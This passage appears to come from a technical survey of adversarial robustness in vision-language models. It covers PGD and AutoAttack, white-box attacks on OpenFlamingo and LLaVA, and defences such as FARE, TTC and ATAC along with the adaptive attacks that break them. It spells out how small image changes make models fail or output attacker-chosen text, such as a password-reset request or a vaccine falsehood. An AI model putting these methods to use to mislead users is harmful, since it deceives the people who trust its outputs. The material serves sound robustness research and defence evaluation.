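Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, get around this by using a second model as a judge. The judge sorts answers into harmful and harmless, maps them to a robot's fixed list of actions, or groups those that mean the same thing. The vote is then taken over these categories. The researchers prove that the radius remains valid as long as the judge is wrong less than half the time.

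The proof assumes two groups and a judge that errs equally often in both directions. If the second assumption fails, the system can certify the wrong result. Suppose a model's answers are harmless for 40% of the noisy copies, and the judge mistakes one in five harmful answers for harmless but never the reverse. The judge will then count 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 52% of the answers as harmless. With enough samples, the system would certify "harmless" for a model that mostly gives harmful answers, even though the judge is right 88% of the time.

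The other obstacle is computing time, since each vote requires a full written answer. Seferis and colleagues found that using 100 noisy copies with LLaVA 1.6 gave about half the radius that 10,000 gave. On four graphics processors, generating answers took 2.8 seconds for 100 copies and about 38 seconds for 1,000. They added noise only to the image, because text has no direct counterpart to Gaussian noise.

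One could also treat each token as a separate classification and certify them in turn. *CertMoE* (2026), a study of certificates for text classifiers, mentions this option but doesn't test it on generated text. The certificate for the whole answer would be only as strong as the one for its least certain token. If "cat" and "kitten" are about equally likely at some point in the answer, the certified radius is close to zero, even though the choice makes no difference to the reader.

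Xia and colleagues certify only the vision encoder because they consider certifying the full written output too computationally demanding and difficult for now. They measure the effect on the answers experimentally. In the LLaVA-1.5 test, the smoothed encoder raised the share of captions that stayed intact under attack from 1% to 63%. The proof doesn't cover this gain, because an attack that can change each pixel value by up to 16/255 can move the image a Euclidean distance of more than 24, while the average certified radius of their encoders was at most about 0.5.

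## Experiments with full access to the model

In a white-box experiment, the tester has full access to the model and knows the right answer for every picture. The aim is to estimate the worst case. If a tester with these advantages can't find a harmful change within the budget, an attacker who knows less probably won't either.

The resulting robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack may succeed on more pictures. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is in real use, because the tester attacks every picture. The tester also has access to the model's weights. A real attacker would have the same access to a product built on an open model such as LLaVA, whose weights anyone can download, but is much less likely to have it for a commercial model whose owner keeps the weights secret.

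### One signed step, then many

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, described above, is the simplest white-box attack. A forward pass through the model gives the loss, and a backward pass, the same calculation that developers use in training, gives the gradient. The tester then moves every colour value by the full budget in the direction of its gradient's sign. The model is often confident in the wrong answers this causes. In the tests on handwritten digits, the deeper network's wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.6%.

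As Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out, the method's purpose is speed, and it doesn't look for the smallest or best change. Its failure on a picture is therefore weak evidence that the picture is robust. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues got better results by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. The standard version of this idea is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes as the benchmark attack for evaluating defences. Its update rule is

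$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. Despite the word "descent" in the method's name, an untargeted attack adds the step to increase the loss. A targeted attack subtracts the step to reduce the loss for the chosen wrong answer.

A toy example shows the mechanics. Suppose a picture has just two grey pixels, with brightness 120 and 60, and a made-up model classifies it as "cat" or "dog". Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the two pixels, counted in steps out of 255. The model's score for "cat" minus its score for "dog" is

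$$m = 0.5 + 0.15a - 0.05b - 0.05ab,$$

and the model answers "cat" as long as $m$ is positive. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, which grows as $m$ falls. With a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 2/255, one step of PGD goes like this:

1. On the unchanged picture $m$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474.
2. The gradient of the loss is −0.057 for the first pixel and +0.019 for the second, so darkening the first and brightening the second will raise the loss.
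3. The signs are −1 and +1. Multiplied by the step size, they change the pixels to 118 and 62.
4. Both values are within 4 of the original, so the projection leaves them alone. Now $m$ is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554.

Further steps give the following values, with the fast gradient sign method in the last row for comparison:

| | First pixel | Second pixel | $m$ | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
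| Original | 120 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.474 | cat |
| PGD, step 1 | 118 | 62 | 0.3 | 0.554 | cat |
| PGD, step 2 | 116 | 60 | −0.1 | 0.744 | dog |
| PGD, step 3 | 116 | 58 | −0.4 | 0.913 | dog |
| PGD, step 4 | 116 | 56 | −0.7 | 1.103 | dog |
| One full step of 4 | 116 | 64 | 0.5 | 0.474 | cat |

In step 3 the update would take the first pixel to 114, and the projection puts it back to 116. The second pixel rises at first and then falls, because the term $ab$ makes the best direction for one pixel depend on the value of the other. The fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient at the original picture, so it brightens the second pixel by the full 4 and leaves the loss unchanged.

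PGD can also get stuck. If the tester starts this attack at 123 and 64, which is within the budget, it moves to 124 and 64 and stays there. At that point $m$ is 0.1 and the answer is still "cat", so a tester who tried only this starting point would wrongly count the picture as robust. Testers therefore often start from a random point within the budget, and may repeat the attack from several such points.

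In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters in real networks by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few pictures. The final losses for each picture were all close together. They concluded that a network that withstands PGD should withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. This was a reasonable guess from the evidence, but it proved too optimistic about PGD as people actually ran it.

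### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size as one of two main reasons why PGD can miss errors. The loss usually stops rising after a few steps, and running the attack for longer helps little if the step size is poor.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, can also make an attack fail. It depends on the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, and when that probability is extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its answers. On one published classifier with a clean accuracy of 81.30%, an improved PGD with the usual loss left 79.67% of answers correct, while AutoAttack, the combination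 of attacks that Croce and Hein proposed, left 40.22%. This is an example of gradient masking, in which an attack fails to find errors that the model still makes.

AutoAttack has four parts:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss. It starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and resumes from the best picture so far.
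- Auto-PGD with a new loss, run against nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another class.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's output scores but no gradients.

The new loss is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, then negated. With scores of 8, 5 and 2, and the first class correct, it is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 still gives −0.5, so large scores don't obscure the direction of attack. The targeted version uses a slightly different divisor.

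A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Combining attacks helps because two attacks with similar success rates often break different pictures, and because each attack fails badly on some models. On one classifier, Auto-PGD with the usual loss left 89.48% of answers correct, while the version with the new loss left none correct.

The attack settings are the same for every model. People who propose a defence usually test it themselves, and they can easily stop tuning an attack once the results favour the defence. Fixed settings remove that choice and make the results comparable.

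Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers whose outputs don't involve randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for 8. One classifier's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. The result for the remaining classifier differed by 0.03 points from the original, which its developers had obtained with a far more computationally intensive version of PGD with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

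### Ordinary classifiers and CLIP

RobustBench's figures indicate how well the best-defended image classifiers perform. The averages below are from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which summarised all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The best figures for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, are from RobustBench's April 2026 listings, and the best ImageNet figure is from Bunzel.

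| Images and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 62.12% |

The best ImageNet model has a clean accuracy of 78.80%. Bunzel reports its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which may be a little too high because the model uses a technique called MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, attacks fitted to a MeanSparse model lowered its robust accuracy to 2.5 points below the AutoAttack result. As of July 2026, the leaderboard had no model newer than 2024.

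All the models in the table have had adversarial training. The version of CLIP that OpenAI released has not, so a fairer comparison is with the undefended classifier at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 ranking, which has a robust accuracy of 0%.

CLIP does no better. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, tested the ViT-B/32 version on 13 image collections with ten steps of PGD, a step size of 1/255 and a random start. At a budget of 4/255, mean accuracy fell from 62.57% to 0.11%, or roughly one correct answer in 900. On seven of the collections it was 0.00%. A few rows show the range:

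| Collection | Clean accuracy | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (everyday objects) | 96.40% | 11.0% | 0.16% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 85.66% | 14.67% | 0.59% |
| OxfordPets (breeds) | 87.44% | 1.04% | 0.00% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 83.88% | 0.70% | 0.00% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.59% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Mean of all 13 | 62.57% | 3.16% | 0.11% |

High accuracy on unaltered images gave little protection against attack. CLIP recognised pet breeds and dishes well in those images but got practically all of them wrong under attack. Even with perturbations limited to 1/255, only about one in twenty of its correct answers stayed correct on average.

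The choice of loss also affects how well an attack works. On six of the collections, Su and Balogh tried an attack at 4/255 that ignores the correct label and pushes the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started. This left 10.04% of answers correct, compared with 0.03% for ordinary PGD. On STL-10, it left 25.10% correct. Moving an embedding a long way doesn't always move it across a boundary between captions. An attacker who knows the right answer can aim for the nearest boundary, which is part of why a white-box test is a worst case.

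At 1/255, ten-step PGD left 2.7% of answers correct on average across the same six collections, and the stronger AutoAttack left 0.07%. On STL-10, the figures were 11.0% and zero. If Su and Balogh kept the step size at 1/255 for this test, every PGD step was as large as the whole budget, which would make the search very coarse. Their AutoAttack figures need some caution because they are identical to two decimal places at 1/255 and 4/255 on all six collections, which could be a copying error.

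### When the output is a sentence

A model that writes captions has no single class probability to attack. Instead, each token has a probability that depends on the image and on the tokens before it. The loss for a whole sentence $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is the sum over its tokens:

$$L = -\sum_{l=1}^{T} \ln p(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, q),$$

where $q$ is the user's prompt and $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens before position $l$. Suppose the correct caption is "a black cat" and the model gives its three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is 0.105 + 0.693 + 0.223 = 1.02. If a change to the image lowers the last two probabilities to 0.1 and 0.2, the loss rises to 4.02. The rest of the attack works as before, with signed steps and projection. For a targeted attack, the tester writes the desired sentence into the formula and lowers the loss instead.

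A caption can be correct even when the loss is high, because the loss measures how likely one particular wording is. The model might switch to another correct wording, such as "a dark kitten". The tester therefore has the model write a new caption for the altered picture and scores that caption separately.

Researchers usually score captions with CIDEr, which compares the new caption with several that people wrote for the same picture. It counts the word sequences they share and gives more weight to rare ones, so sharing "giraffe" adds much more to the score than sharing "a photo of". The lowest possible score is 0, there is no fixed maximum, and good models score above 100 on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) randomly reassigned 1,000 human-written captions to the wrong pictures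 to find out what a useless caption would score. The average was 3.01.

Answers to questions are simpler to score. Several people, often ten, answer each question in advance. Under the usual rule, the model's answer gets full credit if at least three of them gave that answer, and partial credit if one or two did. Accuracy is the average credit over all questions.

### OpenFlamingo in 2023 and LLaVA in 2026

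Schlarmann and Hein were among the first to test a large VLM with full access to the model. Most related work at the time studied users who attack a model to get forbidden output. Schlarmann and Hein instead tested whether a third party could mislead an honest user by planting an altered image, so they limited pixel changes to 1/255 and 4/255, which people would hardly notice. They attacked a 9-billion-parameter version of OpenFlamingo, using 500 steps of Auto-PGD on 1,000 samples from each dataset.

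Without example pictures in the prompt, the CIDEr score on COCO fell from 84.01 to 9.59 at 1/255 and to 1.69 at 4/255, below the 3.01 for randomly reassigned captions. Accuracy on OK-VQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, fell from 34.72% to 1.92% at 1/255 and 1.14% at 4/255.

They also tried to make the model write a particular sentence. A four-word request to reset a password appeared in the output for 51.66% of pictures at 1/255 and for all of them at 4/255. An eight-word false claim about vaccination appeared for 4.00% at 1/255 and 83.80% at 4/255. Longer sentences should be harder to produce because the attack has to make every token likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* that small image changes can steer a VLM's output token by token.

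Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) report the best recent figures for an undefended model of this kind in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They tested LLaVA-1.5 with its standard CLIP encoder and a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 500 random images per dataset. In the weaker of their two attacks, they ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD against one correct caption or answer per image. In the stronger one, they used several correct captions or answers per image, then tried again with more precise arithmetic on the images where the attack had failed.

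| Dataset and score | Clean | Single attack, 4/255 | Single attack, 8/255 | Stronger attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 121.30 | 12.86 | 6.34 | 1.63 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 79.37 | 6.29 | 3.77 | 0.54 |
| VQAv2 (accuracy) | 75.46% | 28.40% | 26.34% | 0% |
| OKVQA (accuracy) | 56.32% | 11.72% | 8.12% | 0% |
| VizWiz (accuracy) | 43.55% | 9.83% | 8.94% | 0% |
| TextVQA (accuracy) | 42.86% | 6.2% | 6.52% | 0% |

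The four question sets differ mostly in the source of their questions. For example, VizWiz has photographs and questions from blind people, and TextVQA has questions about writing in the picture. LLaVA answered no questions correctly on any of the four sets under the stronger attack. In a separate targeted test with 10,000 steps, Malik and colleagues made it produce their chosen caption nearly every time.

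LLaVA did much better than OpenFlamingo on clean images, but the attacks ruined the performance of both. The two studies aren't fully independent evidence, because both models use the same type of CLIP encoder. LLaVA-1.5 was also already three years old in 2026. In both studies, the testers optimised each picture for the same prompt they later used to score it, but someone who puts an altered picture on a website usually can't know what a visitor will ask about it.

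### Steps, precision and sample size

The number of steps can decide whether an attack appears to be possible at all. Schlarmann and Hein varied it on 100 COCO pictures at a budget of 1/255:

| Steps | CIDEr after untargeted attack | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.88 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.39 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.72 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.31 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.49 | 83% |

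Ten steps were plenty against CLIP at 4/255, but a tester who stopped there with OpenFlamingo would have reported that targeted attacks on it don't work. Neither column had clearly levelled off at 5,000 steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole model, so 5,000 steps take 500 times as much computation as ten. Schlarmann and Hein had enough compute for only 500 steps in their main tests, so their targeted success rates at 1/255 are probably too low.

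The LLaVA results call for similar caution. On TextVQA, accuracy under the single attack was slightly higher at 8/255 than at 4/255. Every change that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so a perfect attack would lower accuracy at least as much at 8/255. The search at 8/255 therefore missed more effective changes within its budget.

Numerical precision is another source of such misses. The single attack on LLaVA ran in half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits instead of 32. This saves memory and time, but it keeps only about three significant digits and rounds positive numbers below roughly 0.00000003 to zero, so small gradients can vanish, as they do with overconfident classifiers. On VQAv2 at 8/255, the single attack left LLaVA with 26.34% accuracy, about a third of its clean accuracy, while the stronger attack left it with 0%. Running only the single attack would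 therefore have overstated LLaVA's robustness. The stronger attack changed both the precision and the number of correct answers it worked against, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

Small samples add statistical error. With 500 questions, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and a result of 0 out of 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. These errors are tiny next to a fall from 75% to zero. CIDEr scores are more sensitive to sample size. With 500 steps at 1/255, OpenFlamingo scored 15.72 on 100 COCO pictures and 9.59 on 1,000. Part of this difference may come from how CIDEr is calculated, since testers usually base its weights for rare words on the captions in the test sample. The targeted test on LLaVA used 25 pictures with three target captions each, which is enough to show that the attack nearly always works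 but not to tell a success rate of 95% from one of 99%.

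## Experiments on defences, and attackers who know the defence

In the white-box tests described above, CLIP and LLaVA lost nearly all their accuracy. Developers can try to prevent this by training the model on attacked images (adversarial training), or by adding a step that checks and corrects each image at run time. Adversarial training gives moderate gains that remain when the trained model is attacked directly, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Researchers report much higher figures for run-time defences, but most of those figures come from attacks designed against the model without its defence, and they drop sharply when the attacker takes the defence into account.

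### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training solves a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(F_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most harmful change within the budget. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss. For each batch of images, a training program attacks them with a few steps of projected gradient descent, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. It has to compute new attacks every time because the weights keep changing. With two attack steps per batch, training takes about three times as much computation as usual.

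Repeating CLIP's original training in this way would be very expensive, so most researchers fine-tune only the vision encoder of the released model on a smaller dataset. Chengzhi Mao and colleagues did this in 2022 with TeCoA. It uses the usual classification loss over the class captions, so training pulls the embedding of an attacked cat picture back towards the embedding of "a photo of a cat".

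FARE, which Christian Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and trains the new one to give each attacked image the embedding that the original gave the clean image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_{\text{CLIP}}(x)\|_2^2\Big].$$

The new embeddings stay close to the old ones, so a developer can put a FARE encoder into LLaVA without retraining the language model.

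Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, applied both methods to CLIP using TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They then tested the results on 16 other collections with ten-step PGD:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust at 1/255 | Robust at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP as released | 61.51% | 2.70% | 0.09% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on unaltered images | 55.80% | 2.91% | 0.96% |
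| TeCoA, trained at 1/255 | 40.25% | 26.54% | 6.51% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 35.57% | not given | 10.03% |
| FARE, trained at 1/255 | 51.02% | 20.00% | 1.50% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 46.17% | not given | 3.67% |

TeCoA trained at 1/255 lost 21 points of clean accuracy. Roughly 6 of those points probably come from fine-tuning on a collection as narrow as TinyImageNet, since fine-tuning on unaltered images lowered accuracy by about that much. TeCoA's clean accuracy rose from 57.64% to 70.86% on TinyImageNet but fell from 83.88% to 29.98% on photographs of food. FARE lost less clean accuracy and gained less robustness.

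Xing and colleagues also measured how far random noise moves the embeddings. Adversarial fine-tuning reduced this movement by orders of magnitude. They think this is the main reason the fine-tuned models resist attacks. They also think it is why the models lose accuracy on clean images, because an encoder that hardly reacts to small changes also misses fine distinctions.

These results come from a small CLIP model and a small training dataset. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) reports an average adversarial accuracy of 25.86% across eight datasets for a larger FARE model trained on ImageNet. DeltaCLIP-L, which was adversarially trained on a far larger set of web images, reached 49.86%. So the low figures in the table don't show the limit of adversarial training.

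### Robust encoders inside LLaVA

The same three researchers ran the LLaVA tests in the previous section, and they tried several robust encoders in place of the standard one. One of these, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as LLaVA's usual encoder. Its developers trained it adversarially on web-scale collections of images and captions, without requiring its embeddings to stay close to CLIP's. Malik and colleagues therefore had to train LLaVA's connecting layer and language model to work with it.

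The table gives average CIDEr scores over two caption collections and average accuracy over four question collections. The attacked figures are for the stronger of the two attacks, at 8/255.

| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
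| Encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, then adversarial training of LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Standard CLIP, then adversarial training of LLaVA | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |

Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-L scored about 28 CIDEr points higher than FARE, and its question-answering accuracy was 11.7 percentage points higher. It also did better than FARE on clean images, where it came within about 4 CIDEr points and 3 percentage points of standard CLIP.

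Malik and colleagues argue that staying close to CLIP's embeddings limits how robust an encoder can become. This is plausible because an encoder that reproduces the old embeddings has to preserve some of their fragile detail. But AdvXLCLIP-L also had far more adversarial training data than FARE, so the gain doesn't come from dropping that constraint alone. The encoder trained only on ImageNet also lacked the constraint, and it did worse than FARE. Adversarial training on a very large set of captioned images seems to matter most.

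The last two rows of the table show what happened when they applied the min-max objective to LLaVA as a whole. They attacked each training image with three steps of PGD at 4/255 and updated the connecting layer and language model, keeping the encoder frozen. With the robust encoder, this training raised the caption score under attack by 1.9 CIDEr points and question accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, but lowered them on clean images by 4 CIDEr points and 2.5 percentage points. With standard CLIP, it nearly halved the clean caption score and gave no robustness.

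A likely reason is that an attack at 4/255 can make the standard encoder produce vectors that have little to do with the picture. If the language model trains on such vectors, it learns to ignore the picture and guess a likely caption. Updating the robust encoder as well lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1, apparently because this short training damaged what the encoder had learned in its much longer earlier training.

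Even the best version in the table loses nearly 40% of its correct answers under attack, and none of these models has the kind of guarantee that certified defences provide.

### Correcting each image at run time

A run-time defence leaves the model's weights alone, which makes it cheap to add to a model that is already in use. Xing and colleagues designed one for CLIP called test-time counterattacks (TTC). It turns the attacker's own method against the attacked image:

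1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and measure how far its embedding moves, relative to the embedding's length.
2. If it moves by 20% or more, treat the image as ordinary and classify the noisy version.
3. If it moves less, treat the image as attacked. Run two to five steps of PGD to push its embedding as far as possible from where it was, again changing no colour value by more than 4/255.
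4. Take a weighted average of the changes found at each step, add it to the image and classify the result.

The test in the second step relies on false stability, Xing and colleagues' term for their observation that weak noise moves the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones. The counterattack needs no label because it only has to push the embedding away from its current position. On the 16 collections, TTC's robust accuracy was 39.17% at 1/255 and 20.63% at 4/255, well above that of TeCoA and FARE. Mean clean accuracy fell by only 1.76 and 5.52 points respectively, but on ImageNet the five-step version cut clean accuracy from 59.69% to 34.00%.

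Robust test-time prompt tuning (R-TPT), which Lijun Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes many altered copies of an image and adjusts the text prompts so that CLIP classifies the copies with more confidence. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to copies whose embeddings lie close to those of other copies. In tests by Su and Balogh at 4/255, it had a robust accuracy of 33.05% and a clean accuracy of 60.37% on 13 collections. With 64 copies per image, it took about 916 seconds to process 1,000 images, compared with under 4 seconds for undefended CLIP and 21 for TTC.

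Most of that work may be unnecessary. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik and colleagues compared the full method with the weighted combination of copies alone on a larger CLIP model. The combination alone reached 61.55% adversarial accuracy, and tuning the prompts as well raised it to just 61.92%.

Su and Balogh's own defence, ATAC, corrects the embedding instead of the image. It makes five copies of the image (one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees) and computes the shift from the original's embedding to each copy's. For a clean image, these shifts point in different directions. For an attacked image, they tend to point the same way, because the attack depends on the exact arrangement of pixels and mirroring or rotating the image partly undoes it. If the average cosine similarity between the shifts and their mean is above 0.85, ATAC moves the original embedding by seven times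 the mean shift.

Suppose an attacked cat picture has the embedding (1, 0), the "dog" caption is at (0.96, −0.28) and the "cat" caption is at (0.6, 0.8). The similarities are 0.96 for "dog" and 0.60 for "cat", so CLIP classifies the picture as "dog". If the copies' embeddings average (0.9, 0.2), the mean shift is (−0.1, 0.2), and the corrected embedding is (1, 0) + 7 × (−0.1, 0.2) = (0.3, 1.4). Its similarity is 0.91 with "cat" and −0.07 with "dog", so the classification changes to "cat". The paper's formula subtracts the embeddings in the opposite order, which would push the image further from its copies. This is presumably a misprint, since it contradicts the description, but anyone repeating the work should check the sign.

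### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The previous section described a classifier whose gradients vanished because it was overconfident. A defence can have the same effect. Suppose a program rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Values of 198 and 199 both become 192, so a tiny change makes no difference to the output. The gradient is therefore zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow. But 201 becomes 208, so an attacker who raises a value from 198 to 201 changes what the classifier receives by 16 steps. The measured robust accuracy would be high, although the model might be easier to fool than before.

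In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference of that year. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking. The three researchers broke six of them completely and one partly, using two main techniques:

- For a step that blocks gradients, the attacker runs it normally but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. With the rounding step, it is enough to pretend that the colour values pass through unchanged.
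- For a step that involves chance, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, so that the attack works for most of them. This is called expectation over transformation.

An attack that includes the defence in its calculations is called an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks are central to the advice on evaluating defences that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. They advised developers to state the threat model precisely, attack the complete defended system, and check that the results make sense, for example that giving the attacker a larger budget never helps the defender.

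Testing a defence against adaptive attacks takes skill. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more published defences, even though the developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. In 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences for language models, and most failed against adaptive attacks despite strong results in their original tests.

### ATAC: more accurate under attack than without it

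Su and Balogh first tested ATAC with ordinary ten-step PGD at 4/255. They computed the attack on undefended CLIP and passed the altered images to the defended model. Mean robust accuracy on the 13 collections was 80.94%, while clean accuracy was 60.20%. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photo was taken, the defended model got 16.45% of the unaltered pictures right and 65.55% of the attacked ones.

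These figures can't be worst cases. An attacker who may change each colour value by up to 4 steps may also leave the picture unaltered. If the model gets the unaltered picture wrong, the attacker has succeeded, so true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. ATAC's true robust accuracy on these collections is therefore at most 60.20%, even without a stronger attack.

Su and Balogh noticed the problem and offer a good explanation. Ordinary PGD uses the correct label and pushes the image's embedding away from it by the easiest route. ATAC estimates the direction of that push and reverses it. The attack pushed away from the correct label even when CLIP had misclassified the original picture, so reversing the push moved the embedding towards that label.

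To test this explanation, they changed how much the attack depended on the label. On six collections, where ATAC's clean accuracy averages about 58%, they found:

| Attack, computed on undefended CLIP | Accuracy with ATAC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, 4/255 | 81.36% |
| Ordinary PGD, 127.5/255 | 88.74% |
| PGD stopped at the first wrong answer | 54.13% |
| PGD that pushes the embedding away without using a label | 37.51% |
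| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.44% |

When the attack made less use of the correct label, accuracy dropped below the clean level, as they had predicted. The oddest result is in the second row, where the defended model did better at a budget of 127.5/255 than at 4/255. The larger budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same plain grey, which would reduce any classifier to guessing. The defended model did better because the larger attack gave ATAC a clearer direction to reverse.

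AutoAttack, a stronger standard attack, didn't reveal the weakness either. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, ATAC's accuracy on six collections was 60.23%, again above its clean accuracy of 59.14%. AutoAttack alters only the pictures that a model already classifies correctly, so accuracy can't rise above the clean figure when a tester runs it on the defended model. Su and Balogh must have run it on undefended CLIP here too.

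They then built two adaptive attacks that include the copies and the correction in the gradient calculation. Both replace ATAC's yes-or-no threshold with a smooth one, so that gradients can pass through it. The "Avoid" attack is designed to keep the copies' shifts inconsistent, so that ATAC does not correct the wrong embedding. The "Lure" attack makes the shifts consistent, so that ATAC does correct the embedding, and steers the correction towards a wrong answer.

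| Collection | Clean | Ordinary PGD | Avoid | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 52.65% | 86.27% | 11.25% | 5.83% |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 79.10% | 90.86% | 47.50% | 15.83% |
| OxfordPets (breeds) | 85.15% | 87.46% | 45.83% | 10.83% |
| StanfordCars (car models) | 51.41% | 70.80% | 18.33% | 4.17% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 37.28% | 66.57% | 9.17% | 6.25% |
| DTD (textures) | 38.46% | 76.06% | 15.42% | 3.33% |

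Su and Balogh report that ATAC's mean robust accuracy is 76.67% under ordinary PGD and 7.21% under Lure. They attacked TTC in a similar way, and its robust accuracy fell from 16.46% to 1.28%. Some of these means don't quite match the individual results (ATAC's rows average 79.67% and 7.71%), but the drop is about the same size with either set of figures.

Su and Balogh call the remaining 7.21% nontrivial, but it is an upper bound, because both adaptive attacks ran for only ten steps and an attacker could try both on each picture and keep whichever works. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably 240 pictures per collection, which is plenty to detect a drop this large. Su and Balogh also count it in ATAC's favour that attacking it takes 0.65 seconds per picture, against 0.15 for TTC, but the extra half-second is unlikely to deter anyone.

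On these six collections, ATAC may well still offer a better trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness than the TeCoA model that Xing and colleagues adversarially trained at 4/255. That model averages 6.8% under attack, about the same as ATAC under Lure, but its clean accuracy is only 32.5%, compared with 57.3% for ATAC. The huge gain in robustness implied by the headline figures, 80.94% for ATAC and 8.54% for TeCoA, disappears when the attacker knows about ATAC.

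### Is an unaware attacker realistic?

Some researchers now publish an adaptive test alongside the usual ones. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, extended TTC into a defence called MAC. It counterattacks the image and an altered copy together, adjusts the strength of each counterattack to the apparent damage, and averages the results. When 100-step PGD at 4/255 targeted CLIP without the defence, MAC had a robust accuracy of 45.2% on ten collections, compared with 6.8% for TTC. When Kim and Um attacked the complete defence, MAC's robust accuracy fell to 17.5%. Even this figure may be too high, because they approximated the gradient by treating the entire defence as if it left the image unchanged, which is crude for such a complicated step.

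Their table also gives results for other defences under the attack they designed for MAC, including 36.2% for R-TPT. The attack wasn't adapted to R-TPT, so the result is weak evidence of how R-TPT would do against an attacker who knew about it, and it doesn't show that R-TPT resists adaptive attacks better than MAC does.

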